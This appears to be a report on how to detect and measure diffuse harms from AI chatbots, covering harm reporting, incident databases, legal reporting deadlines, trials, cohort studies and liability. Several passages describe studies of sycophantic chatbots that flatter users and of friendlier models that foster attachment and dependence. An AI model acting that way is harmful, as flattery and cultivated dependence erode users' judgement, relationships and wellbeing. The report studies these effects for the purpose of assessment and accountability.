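Health records would have given an earlier warning. Patadia and colleagues used the records of about 30 million people in four European countries and found a signal as early as the third quarter of 2000. Heart attacks were 4.5 times as common during Vioxx use as at other times. That figure is probably too high, because the method did not correct for other differences between users and non-users. In practice, the data might also have arrived up to a year late. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British records and compared Vioxx users more carefully, both with one another and with themselves at earlier times. They found that the risk could have been detected two or three years after launch, depending on the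 method.

Loneliness and depression are common, so if a chatbot made them slightly more common, the extra cases would be hard to notice, as were the extra heart attacks caused by the painkiller Vioxx. Medical records could have exposed Vioxx early, because researchers could link prescriptions to heart attacks in the same patients. Researchers usually can't make that link for a chatbot, because the company holds the logs of how much someone uses it, while any mention of depression may be in a doctor's notes.

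### Reports from people who use AI systems

Dai and colleagues propose a version of drug safety reporting for AI, which they call aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular system describe their experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves, and decides in advance which patterns will lead to action. As far as Dai and colleagues know, no public scheme of this kind is in mainstream use for AI.

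The company that makes an AI system could collect reports of harm, as could an organisation that uses it or an outsider such as a regulator or charity. OpenAI could match reports about ChatGPT to its own updates and restore an earlier version, but it could also ignore the results. A hospital that collects doctors' reports on an AI note-taking tool can press the vendor to fix it. An outsider knows little beyond what the reports contain, though it can go to the press or the courts.

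Combining reports can reveal who is at risk. After COVID-19 vaccination began, doctors noticed scattered cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of the combined reports helped show that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. If reports about the benefits adviser recorded each claimant's first language, a similar analysis might show that the adviser gives worse answers to people writing in a second language.

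Volunteers have already tested an online platform in a similar way. In 2020 and 2021 they installed a browser extension from Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, and reported YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and people in non-English-speaking countries had the worst experience. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

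Social media can provide early hints without a formal scheme. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of Reddit posts about ChatGPT that found descriptions of using it for therapy, companionship or emotional support became substantially more common after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Someone watching could have spotted the trend almost immediately. But the posts could not show how many people used ChatGPT this way, or whether GPT-4o caused the increase.

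People must notice a problem before they can report it, which is the main weakness of any reporting scheme. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the sycophantic replies, so few would have complained about them. A claimant whom the benefits adviser wrongly discourages may never learn of the mistake. A scheme can partly make up for this by accepting reports from relatives, who may see that someone is becoming dependent on a chatbot before that person does. Staff could also check a random sample of the benefits adviser's answers.

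### Incident databases and what companies disclose

Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three of these databases and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. It also checked whether the companies involved had warned investors about that type of risk. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The study could compare filings from before and after the event for 1,901 incidents.

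They classed 315 of these incidents, about one in six, as arising at the "systemic layer", meaning that the harm came from an AI system's effects on society rather than from its capabilities or its interaction with a person. In a separate classification, 169 incidents were "social system harms", which damage public information or democratic processes, or concentrate power. The two groups share 103 incidents. In one example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent.

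Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for half of the incidents. They did so for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, about 40 percent of incidents at the systemic layer, and only 2 percent of social system harms (four of 169). Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents.

Disclosure has improved overall. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in filings fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. For social system harms, though, the share was 99 percent before 2024 and has been 96 percent since. Allmendinger and colleagues think this is because a company's investors have little to fear from a harm that falls on everyone, since no particular person can sue over it. The filings are consistent with this explanation, but the researchers could not observe what each incident cost the company.

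The 315 incidents also do not measure how much diffuse harm AI does. A person's growing dependence on a chatbot would probably be classified as a problem of human interaction rather than a systemic one, and if no journalist wrote about it, the databases would not include it. The study counts an ongoing episode as one incident, however many people it affects.

The disclosure figures have other limits. They leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not among the registered companies. AI models did most of the classification, although they agreed closely with a human coder on samples. The standard for disclosure was also lenient, because a vague sentence about inaccurate AI could count as disclosing the risk behind a specific error.

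Public disclosure can still be useful. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that injuries in US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

Laws on AI are beginning to require companies to report some incidents to governments:

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |
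| | A death | 10 days |
| | A widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice, for models with systemic risk | Much the same events, with the same deadlines | 2 to 15 days |
| | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as harm from a catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
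| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |

The EU deadlines are the latest permitted dates, and the AI Act requires a provider to report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. Few providers are likely to have had to report under the Act so far, because the rules for Annex III systems do not apply until December 2027.

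The EU AI Act's deadlines for reporting serious incidents suit events that happen on a particular date. If a chatbot update makes 100 million people slightly lonelier, the provider may never become aware of a serious incident, so the deadline may never start to run. An individual case could qualify if the chatbot was part of a high-risk system, for example if it persuaded someone to stop taking their medication and that person became seriously ill. Even then, the deadline would not start until the provider learned of the illness.

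Drug safety reporting depends on large numbers of ordinary complaints as well as reports of disasters. A regulator that receives only a few severe cases a year cannot calculate a useful reporting ratio. The public will also learn little from reports of serious AI incidents. As Allmendinger and colleagues note, providers of high-risk systems in the EU must report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. California's emergency services office will publish only an anonymised annual summary.

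### What companies know and what others can find out

The provider of a chatbot normally has information that nobody outside the company can get: how many people used each version, how often they came back, what they wrote, and how they behaved in A/B tests. It seldom knows what happened to those people afterwards. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) describes how others have different pieces of the evidence. Cloud companies know which businesses use a model, application developers know what people do with it, and the people affected know how it affected them.

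Companies can study conversations without having staff read all of them. Anthropic's Clio groups similar conversations and has Claude label each group, which helps the company find uses it did not expect. Clio might show that many people ask Claude about quarrels with their partners, but not how many of those couples later separated or how many would have separated anyway.

Outsiders have access to much less information. Vadlamani and colleagues note that independent researchers can usually only send a system inputs and study its outputs, while auditors the company trusts may see internal documents, and regulators may see more. An independent researcher can measure how often a chatbot flatters simulated users, but not how often it flatters real ones.

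More access to data would not settle disputes over how to define harm. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk of reoffending for both groups. Both used the same data but defined fairness differently. Similarly, before an auditor could measure dependence on a chatbot, people would need to agree on what counts as dependence.

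In 2024, Stein and Dunlop found that governments still lacked the power to obtain data on how businesses were using AI models, except in particular cases such as merger inquiries. By contrast, Britain's statistics office continuously receives anonymised payment data from card companies. Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can now require information from providers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. The Digital Services Act lets regulators and approved researchers obtain data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they measure and monitor harm to children and teenagers from companion chatbots. But these powers mostly depend on an official or researcher knowing what to ask for, and none provides a steady flow of figures like the card data.

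Privacy limits what anyone should collect. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and political views, and Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of these conversations would restrict political freedom. Privacy rules also limit companies, as they did when Anthropic's engineers were trying to trace the faults of August 2025. Publishing only totals protects individuals but can hide harm to small groups. If a company left out any group of fewer than 1,000 users, a fault that affected 300 speakers of a rare language would not appear in its figures.

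The conflict between collecting evidence and protecting privacy is greater when harm develops slowly. The AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, which may be too short to study a dependence that develops over two years. But EU data protection law forbids companies from keeping personal data for longer than they need it.

Privacy is a good reason to withhold transcripts, but not the number of people who use each version. Companies may want to hide that number from competitors, but a regulator could keep it confidential. The regulator in the earlier example could then calculate the number of dependence reports per million users of each version. This would not be the rate of dependence, because most people never report it, but fixing unrelated faults could no longer make a version look worse.

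Researchers could track what happens to people over time by asking volunteers to share their chatbot history and medical records. Relying on volunteers would solve much of the privacy problem, but it could bias the sample, since the people most dependent on a chatbot may be the least willing to let anyone see how they use it.

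## Estimating how much diffuse harm a system causes

Reports, medical records and chat logs can show that many of a chatbot's users are lonely, but not how lonely they would have been without it. OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million people a week may be unusually attached to ChatGPT doesn't show this either.

Suppose *Y*₁ is someone's loneliness score after a year with a chatbot, and *Y*₀ is the score the same person would have had after that year without it. The chatbot's effect on that person is *Y*₁ − *Y*₀, but researchers can observe only one of the two scores. They can still estimate an average effect if they find other people whose scores can stand in for the missing ones.

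Assessors also have to decide what to compare the system with. A government considering a ban on companion chatbots for children would want to know how children fare without them. When OpenAI was deciding whether to withdraw the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the relevant comparison was the previous version. An update could make people lonelier than the previous version did but still leave them less lonely than they would be with no chatbot.

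### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

Lonely people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot. Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, of whom 2,000 are lonely. Half of the lonely people use a chatbot, as do a quarter of the others, so there are 3,000 users. Over the next year, 20 percent of the lonely people and 5 percent of the others become depressed, whether or not they use the chatbot. That comes to 300 of the 3,000 users (10 percent) and 500 of the 7,000 non-users (about 7.1 percent). Users are therefore 40 percent more likely than non-users to become depressed, even though the chatbot caused none of the cases.

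Researchers could fix the problem in this town by comparing lonely users with lonely non-users, but in a real town, users and non-users would also differ in ways nobody had measured, such as whether they had recently divorced.

Non-users may not be a clean comparison group either. Some will use another company's chatbot, which makes the difference between the groups look smaller. Others may be affected by someone else's use. If a man confides in a chatbot and stops phoning his brother, the brother may become lonelier, even though researchers would count him as a non-user.

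An average can also hide harm to some users. If a tenth of users become lonelier by 0.5 standard deviations and the rest become less lonely by 0.05, average loneliness rises by only 0.005. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a study in which people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. This association has the same weakness as the comparison in the town, but it suggests that researchers should examine this group separately.

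Eventually there may be too few non-users left to study. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey in which about three-quarters of US teenagers had used an AI companion. The remaining quarter may differ from users in other ways, such as having stricter parents.

### Randomised trials of chatbots

Random assignment removes the bias that arises when people choose for themselves whether to use a chatbot. If researchers toss a coin for each participant, lonely people will be about equally common in both groups, as will people with any other trait, measured or not. A later difference between the groups that is too large for chance must then come from what the researchers assigned, which may not be the same as using a chatbot.

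A 2025 trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is a good example. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), describes the outcomes, which were loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use.

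In the updated results, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. The heaviest users had worse outcomes, but participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so this does not show that heavy use caused them. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show whether ChatGPT itself made people lonelier. With about 327 people for each kind of interface, it was also too small to detect a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, which takes thousands.

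*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 participants to either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. It found no overall effect on loneliness or social health. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of around 0.4 standard deviations or larger, which would be very large for a diffuse harm.

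Larger trials have since varied the chatbot's behavior. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026) assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot running on GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral chatbot.

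The difference in satisfaction is 0.2 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the neutral one about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. No individual could notice an effect this small, but it could matter a great deal across hundreds of millions of people.

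The result may not apply that widely. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and the sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect on how much time people spent with others, how well they felt others understood them, or how willing they were to admit they might be wrong. The researchers also chose topics where flattery was likely to do harm, such as ending a friendship. The effects were not concentrated among people with weak social networks, which fits poorly with the Stanford finding, although the two studies measured different things.

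Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the friendliness of an open-weight model, Llama-3.1-70B, like a dose. They added or subtracted a fixed pattern in the model's internal calculations to produce five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and tried to befriend the user. They assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks.

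The friendlier versions made people sadder at the end of conversations, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Both effects peaked at a moderate level of friendliness, close to that of typical models released in 2025. For some participants, sadness at parting grew over the month while enjoyment fell, a pattern Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependence. There was one extra case for every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 if the conversations were also about emotional topics. The pattern is not a medical diagnosis, and the comparison was with a cold chatbot rather than no chatbot.

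Friendliness had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). This is much more informative than a null result from 183 people, because it makes a large average effect over one month unlikely. It does not rule out an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. In the earlier loneliness example, an effect of that size would leave 300,000 more people in need of help among 100 million users.

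Trial organisers often cannot stop participants from using chatbots, but they can encourage a random subset to use them. Suppose offering a free subscription raises the share of people using a chatbot from 30 to 50 percent, and average loneliness is 0.01 standard deviations higher in the group that got the offer. If the offer affects loneliness only by getting people to use a chatbot, then chatbot use raised loneliness by an average of 0.01 ÷ 0.20, or 0.05 standard deviations, among those the offer persuaded. The estimate does not apply to people who would have used a chatbot anyway, who may include the heaviest users.

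### Taking the system away

When nearly everyone uses a product, researchers can still estimate its effects by paying some people to stop. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues studied about 1,700 US Facebook users who were willing to leave the site for four weeks for $102 or less, and paid a randomly chosen group to do so before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left gained about an hour a day, which they spent partly watching television and partly with friends and family. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. They also knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. After the payments ended, they used Facebook about a fifth less than the others.

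A much larger experiment before the 2020 election found smaller effects. Users who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on a measure of happiness, depression and anxiety than those who left for only the first week. The difference for Instagram was 0.04. These are good estimates of what happens when one person leaves a social network that everyone else still uses.

The effect could be quite different if everyone left together, because someone who leaves alone misses what their friends are doing. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked US college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks. On average, they wanted $59 if other students stayed on it, but would have paid $28 to have everybody, including themselves, taken off. An experiment that removed students one at a time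 would not have measured most of this difference.

A chatbot's value to a user may depend less on what their friends use, which would make individual withdrawal experiments easier to interpret. But losing a chatbot can itself cause distress. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, distress at parting rose in the last week, as participants faced losing daily access, and 44 percent gave up some of their own time to say goodbye to the model. A one-week withdrawal experiment might therefore find that people felt worse without their chatbot, even if they would have been happier after three months. Researchers would also have to check that participants had not switched to another chatbot.

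Outages and bans sometimes create unplanned experiments by removing access to a system. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT, and the company blocked Italian users for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy began using tools that get around such blocks. The study is useful evidence of short-term reliance on ChatGPT for work, but it cannot show how years of use affect friendships, because people could evade the ban within days.

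A change made worldwide at once is harder to learn from. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for everyone, then restored it for paying users after complaints. Researchers could compare people's moods before and after the removal, but they would have no similar group that had kept GPT-4o. Paying users got it back, but they probably differed from other users in how attached they were to it.

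### Staggered release to whole communities

A company or public body that plans to give a system to everyone can randomise who gets it first. Those who get it later serve as the comparison group, and nobody has to go without permanently. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned whole classes to start using AI tools either immediately or a term later (*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*). The comparison ends when the later classes start, so the trial can't measure the effects of several years of use.

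Randomising whole classes, schools or towns also captures effects that spread between people. Suppose 100 offices plan to adopt the hypothetical benefits adviser, and a regulator randomly chooses 50 to start in January and 50 to start in July. By comparing new claims per thousand residents in the two sets of areas before July, the regulator could detect claims lost because people gave up after a discouraging answer or because a neighbour told them not to bother.

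The price is precision. People in one place resemble one another, so each extra person from the same place adds less information than a person from somewhere new. Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of people in each cluster and *ρ* is how closely people in the same cluster resemble one another, from 0 to 1. If 2,000 people live in each area and *ρ* is only 0.01, the design effect is about 21, so 200,000 people provide about as much information as 9,500 chosen separately. Even with all 100 offices, the regulator might fail to detect a half-percent fall in claims.

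Facebook's early release was staggered but not randomised. It opened to Harvard students in February 2004 and then to one college after another. For *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that already had Facebook with changes at colleges that did not yet have it. They found that Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations.

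That figure is close to the 0.09 from the first deactivation experiment, but it measures the effect on a whole campus, including students who never joined but whose friends did. Elite colleges generally got Facebook first, so the estimate depends on the assumption that, without Facebook, mental health would have changed in the same way at all the colleges.

### What three trials of AI tutors compared

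Even randomised trials can produce different estimates. Three trials published in 2026 found that AI tutors or teaching tools helped students, but the estimated gains ranged from 0.06 to 0.32 standard deviations. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports on Google's Gemini, and *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports on Khan Academy's tutor Khanmigo. Li, Bray and colleagues ran the third trial at 19 universities.

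| Trial | What students received | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Ghahramani | Gemini in about half of maths lessons for eight weeks, led by teachers | +0.26 in maths |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Khan Academy with Khanmigo in daily remedial maths sessions | +0.06 to +0.08 over a school year |
| Li, Bray and colleagues | AI tools that each instructor designed for the class | +0.32 in exams without AI |

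The differences may be real, because the trials tested different tools on different students. In Oreopoulos and Low's Tennessee trial, the typical student messaged the tutor on only a third of practice days. In Sierra Leone, 69 percent of students met or exceeded the usage target. Li, Bray and colleagues covered 33 types of AI use, so their result supports letting instructors design their own tools but doesn't show that any particular tool works.

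The choice of comparison also affects what each result means. The students in Oreopoulos and Low's study gained about as much as others do from Khan Academy without AI, so the AI tutor may have contributed little to the gain. The Sierra Leone trial compared Gemini lessons with ordinary lessons, so part of the benefit could have come from the training and attention teachers received.

Individual students' results can differ from these averages. In Sierra Leone, stronger students gained the most, which could widen the gap between them and their classmates. The trial randomised 48 classrooms in 12 schools, and *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that the main analysis covered 1,423 of the 1,763 enrolled students. If the weakest students were the most likely to miss the final test, the trial could have understated that gap.

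Researchers also have to choose the right time to measure. In a 2025 study of nearly a thousand Turkish high school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that those given an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than those without one. On an exam taken without the chatbot, the same students scored 17 percent worse than those who had never had it. An assessor who looked only at the practice sessions would have missed this harm and judged the chatbot a success.

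### Following people for a year

Trials rarely last more than a few months, so most evidence about longer use comes from cohort studies, which survey the same people repeatedly without assigning anyone to use or avoid a chatbot. These surveys can show whether loneliness or chatbot use tends to rise first.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People who increased their use of social chatbots later reported feeling more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn finds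 it intuitive that lonely people turn to AI, but is more surprised that this might make them lonelier. The evidence that chatbot use increases loneliness is weaker because it rests on one question in an exploratory analysis.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and reached 439 of them about a year later. People who used it intensively at first tended to keep doing so. Those still heavily engaged at follow-up spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. The researchers measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so the chatbot may have displaced human company, or people may have turned to it after losing touch with friends.

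Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not complete the follow-up. The study would understate the harm if the people who had become most isolated dropped out, and overstate it if those who had recovered lost interest and dropped out. Zhang and colleagues adjusted some of their analyses for dropout, but no adjustment can recover the missing answers.

So far, the trials give better evidence of causation than the cohort studies, which cover a year but don't establish what caused what, though the trials last only a few weeks. A company could combine the strengths of both by randomly keeping a small share of users on a less sycophantic version for a year and surveying both groups throughout.

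### Harm that no single reply contains

Li, Jiang and Liu argued in October 2026 that safety assessments concentrate on catastrophes, individual outputs and identifiable incidents, and so underestimate harms that depend on a history of use. The need for long studies is central to this argument, which they call the Trajectory Neglect Thesis. A company that samples a million replies and finds none unacceptable hasn't shown that years of such replies are safe.

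Gradual harm may get less attention than catastrophes or dangerous answers for three reasons. First, a catastrophe is easy to picture and a dangerous answer can be copied and inspected, but a slow loss of confidence in one's own judgement leaves no comparable record. Second, the cause of gradual harm is harder to establish, because isolation may lead to chatbot use as well as result from it. Third, measuring gradual harm requires more decisions about which outcome to follow, for how long, and how large a change matters.

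Much of the argument draws on social media research, which found that people whose posts expressing moral outrage won approval were more likely to express it again. It also found that the link between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some adolescents, negative for others, and weak or absent for the rest. Li, Jiang and Liu suggest that a chatbot could create a tighter feedback loop than a social media feed, because it can ask someone what is worrying them, tailor its reply to them, and remember their answer next time.

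Kirk and colleagues' trial supports part of the thesis. In the first conversation, participants rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points, while attachment had grown. A company that tested only first impressions would have overestimated how much people liked the friendly versions and missed most of the attachment.

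But the thesis can only suggest where to look for harm, not establish that it exists. Li, Jiang and Liu present no new data, and they say that similarities with social media do not prove that chatbots have similar effects. Repetition can also help people, since they learn through practice, and a study they cite found that AI companions reduced loneliness for a short time after use. The most obvious risk of the argument is that people will treat missing evidence as a sign of hidden harm. Li, Jiang and Liu try to prevent this by requiring assessors to name an adverse outcome and test whether AI use leads to it.

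Tracking how people use a system over time is also expensive and can intrude on their privacy. One proposal is therefore to require more evidence for a product that gives personal advice every day than for a tool that performs one isolated task. Testing with simulated users would be a cheap way to find out whether a chatbot becomes more flattering over 50 sessions, but it couldn't show whether real people become lonelier as a result.

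### From an effect to a number of cases

Once researchers have an estimate of how much a system raises a risk, they can estimate how many cases it accounts for. Epidemiologists use the population attributable fraction, the share of all cases that would not have occurred without the exposure:

PAF = *p* × (*RR* − 1) ÷ [1 + *p* × (*RR* − 1)]

Here *p* is the share of the population exposed, and *RR* is the relative risk, the risk among exposed people divided by the risk they would have had without exposure. Suppose 30 percent of adults use a chatbot and it raises their risk of depression by 10 percent, so *RR* is 1.1. The fraction is 0.03 ÷ 1.03, or about 2.9 percent. If there are 100,000 cases of depression a year, about 2,900 would not have occurred without the chatbot.

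The 100,000 cases already include the extra ones, so dividing by 1.03 gives the number that would have occurred without the chatbot, about 97,100. The extra cases are 3 percent of that, or about 2,900.

The formula cannot correct a bad estimate of the relative risk. In the imaginary town, 30 percent of adults also used a chatbot, and their risk appeared to be 40 percent higher because lonely people were more likely to use one. The chatbot had caused none of the cases, but putting a relative risk of 1.4 into the formula would attribute 10.7 percent of them to it, or 10,700 of every 100,000.

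Even an unbiased estimate can have a wide margin of error. If a trial's confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 0.95 to 1.25, the chatbot could be preventing about 1,500 cases a year or causing about 7,000. Anyone who publishes the estimate of 2,900 should include that range.

The number of attributable cases also grows with the number of users. If use doubled to 60 percent of adults and the relative risk stayed at 1.1, about 5,700 of every 100,000 cases would be attributable to the chatbot, even if the chatbot itself had not changed. To evaluate an update, a regulator would instead compare users' risk under the new version with what their risk would have been under the previous one.

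The fraction has three limits. It is a net figure, so 2,900 extra cases could mean that the chatbot caused 5,000 and prevented 2,100. It assumes that non-users are unaffected, so it would leave out the harm to the man's brother, who became lonelier. And the fractions for different causes can add up to more than 100 percent. If someone became depressed only because they had both lost their job and come to rely on a chatbot, removing either cause would have prevented the depression, so the case counts fully towards both fractions. The fraction therefore can't be used to divide blame among causes, and it can't be used to identify which patients belong to the 2,900, which makes it awkward evidence in court.

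### Adding up the effects of many systems

A person may use one company's chatbot at work, another's at home and a third inside a shopping app, and small harms from each may add up. Environmental planners have long used cumulative effects assessment to deal with a similar problem, in which each factory on a river stays within its permit but their combined pollution still kills fish. US regulations of 1978 described the causes of such harm as "individually minor but collectively significant actions". The federal government withdrew those regulations in 2025, but EU law still requires developers of large projects to consider how their projects' effects combine with those of existing and approved projects.

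A cumulative impact assessment starts from something worth protecting, such as the salmon in a river, whereas an ordinary assessment starts from the project. Planners choose an area and a period, list everything that affects the salmon there, and estimate the combined effect. They then ask what a new factory would add and whether the salmon could withstand it.

For AI, an authority might aim to protect the share of eligible people in a region who receive their benefits. It would list the influences on that share: the benefits adviser, the housing authority's chatbot, the general chatbots that people consult at home, and changes unrelated to AI, such as the closure of telephone lines. It might find that each system discourages a few people from claiming, and that these are mostly the same people because all the systems misread the same kind of writing.

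Effects can also combine inside a single product. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical support chatbot for employees. A worker types that they feel overwhelmed. One component retrieves their messages about deadlines and late nights, another company's classifier labels the case a crisis, and a third component acts on the label, so the worker's momentary stress ends up in a formal report. Each component may do what its maker intended, and usually none of the companies can see the whole sequence.

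The combined effect of several systems can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose each of two chatbots, used alone, reduces the time a person spends with friends by 20 minutes a week. Someone who uses both might lose 40 minutes, only 20 if time with one chatbot mostly replaces time with the other, or more than 40 if the two together make it easy to stop calling people altogether. Researchers can find out which happens by randomly assigning people to give up one chatbot, the other, both or neither.

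Cumulative assessment combines causal estimates and cannot replace them. A regulator or public health body is better placed to do it than a single deployer, which cannot see how its claimants use other systems. A deployer may also have the conflict of interest seen in environmental practice, where the company proposing a project often prepares the assessment and has little reason to investigate everyone else's effects or to conclude that its own would make the total too high.

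Planners also need a baseline. If each new assessment of a river treats its current state as normal, salmon can decline for decades without any assessment recording a large loss. Similarly, an authority that began measuring loneliness in 2027 would start with a population that had already been using chatbots for years. It could go back to surveys from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but many of those describe people who had just lived through a pandemic.

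## Assigning responsibility when many contribute

A chatbot could cause thousands of cases of depression without anyone affected being able to win compensation. In an ordinary civil case, a claimant has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused their injury. Population studies may show how many extra cases of depression there were, but not who suffered them.

### The probability of causation

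Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot, and 1,000 of them would have become depressed this year without it. The chatbot raises the risk by 10 percent, so 1,100 become depressed. Only 100 of the 1,100 cases are extra, or about 9 percent. If nothing else distinguishes one depressed user from another, there is a 9 percent chance that the chatbot caused any given user's depression. This is the probability of causation:

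PC = (*RR* − 1) ÷ *RR*

Here *RR* is the relative risk, which is 1.1 in this example. Unlike the population attributable fraction, the formula counts only cases among users. The result is above 50 percent only if the chatbot more than doubles the risk (*RR* > 2). All 1,100 claimants would therefore lose, including the 100 whom the chatbot harmed.

The painkiller Vioxx would have failed this test. In the trial that led to its withdrawal, *RR* was about 1.7 and the probability of causation was about 42 percent. Merck still agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the US claims.

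American courts disagree on how strictly to apply the doubling rule. In 1992 New Jersey's highest court declined to require an *RR* of 2. It allowed experts to combine a smaller increase in risk with evidence about the individual, such as the absence of other risk factors. In a 1997 case about the morning sickness drug Bendectin, the Texas Supreme Court largely adopted the rule for claimants who rely on population studies.

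### What the formula assumes

The relative risk must measure an effect, not just a difference between kinds of people. In the imaginary town where the chatbot caused no depression, the misleading *RR* of 1.4 would give a 29 percent probability that the chatbot caused any given case.

The formula also assumes that the chatbot never prevents depression. Suppose it prevents 200 of the 1,000 cases that would have happened anyway and causes 300 new ones. There are still 1,100 cases, but the chatbot caused 27 percent of them rather than the 9 percent the formula gives. Timing creates a similar problem. If a chatbot makes someone depressed this year who would otherwise have become depressed next year, a two-year study finds no extra case, though that person has lost a year of good health. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out in 1988 that the number of extra cases can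 therefore be smaller than the number to which an exposure contributed.

The average may also be wrong for the claimant. If a chatbot triples the risk for the heaviest tenth of users and has no effect on the rest, the overall *RR* is 1.2 and the probability of causation is 17 percent, but for a heavy user it is 67 percent. A claimant who can prove heavy use and cite a study of heavy users could win.

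Much of the evidence about individuals is statistical. A psychiatrist who blames a patient's depression on a chatbot, for example, is partly relying on experience with similar patients. This weakens some critics' objection that courts shouldn't use figures about a group to judge what happened to one person. The effect on companies is a more serious problem. A company with an *RR* of 1.9 would pay nothing even though it caused 47 percent of its users' cases, but at an *RR* of 2.1 it could have to pay for every case, though it caused only 52 percent.

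### Dividing liability by probability or market share

One solution is to pay each claimant in proportion to the probability that the company caused their harm, as the legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed for mass exposure cases in 1984. If each of the 1,100 depressed users lost $50,000, each would receive about $4,500. The company would pay $5 million in total, which equals the losses in the 100 cases it caused. However, the 100 people it harmed would receive only a small part of their losses, and most of the money would go to people it had not harmed. Few people would sue separately for $4,500, so the scheme would need a way to combine claims.

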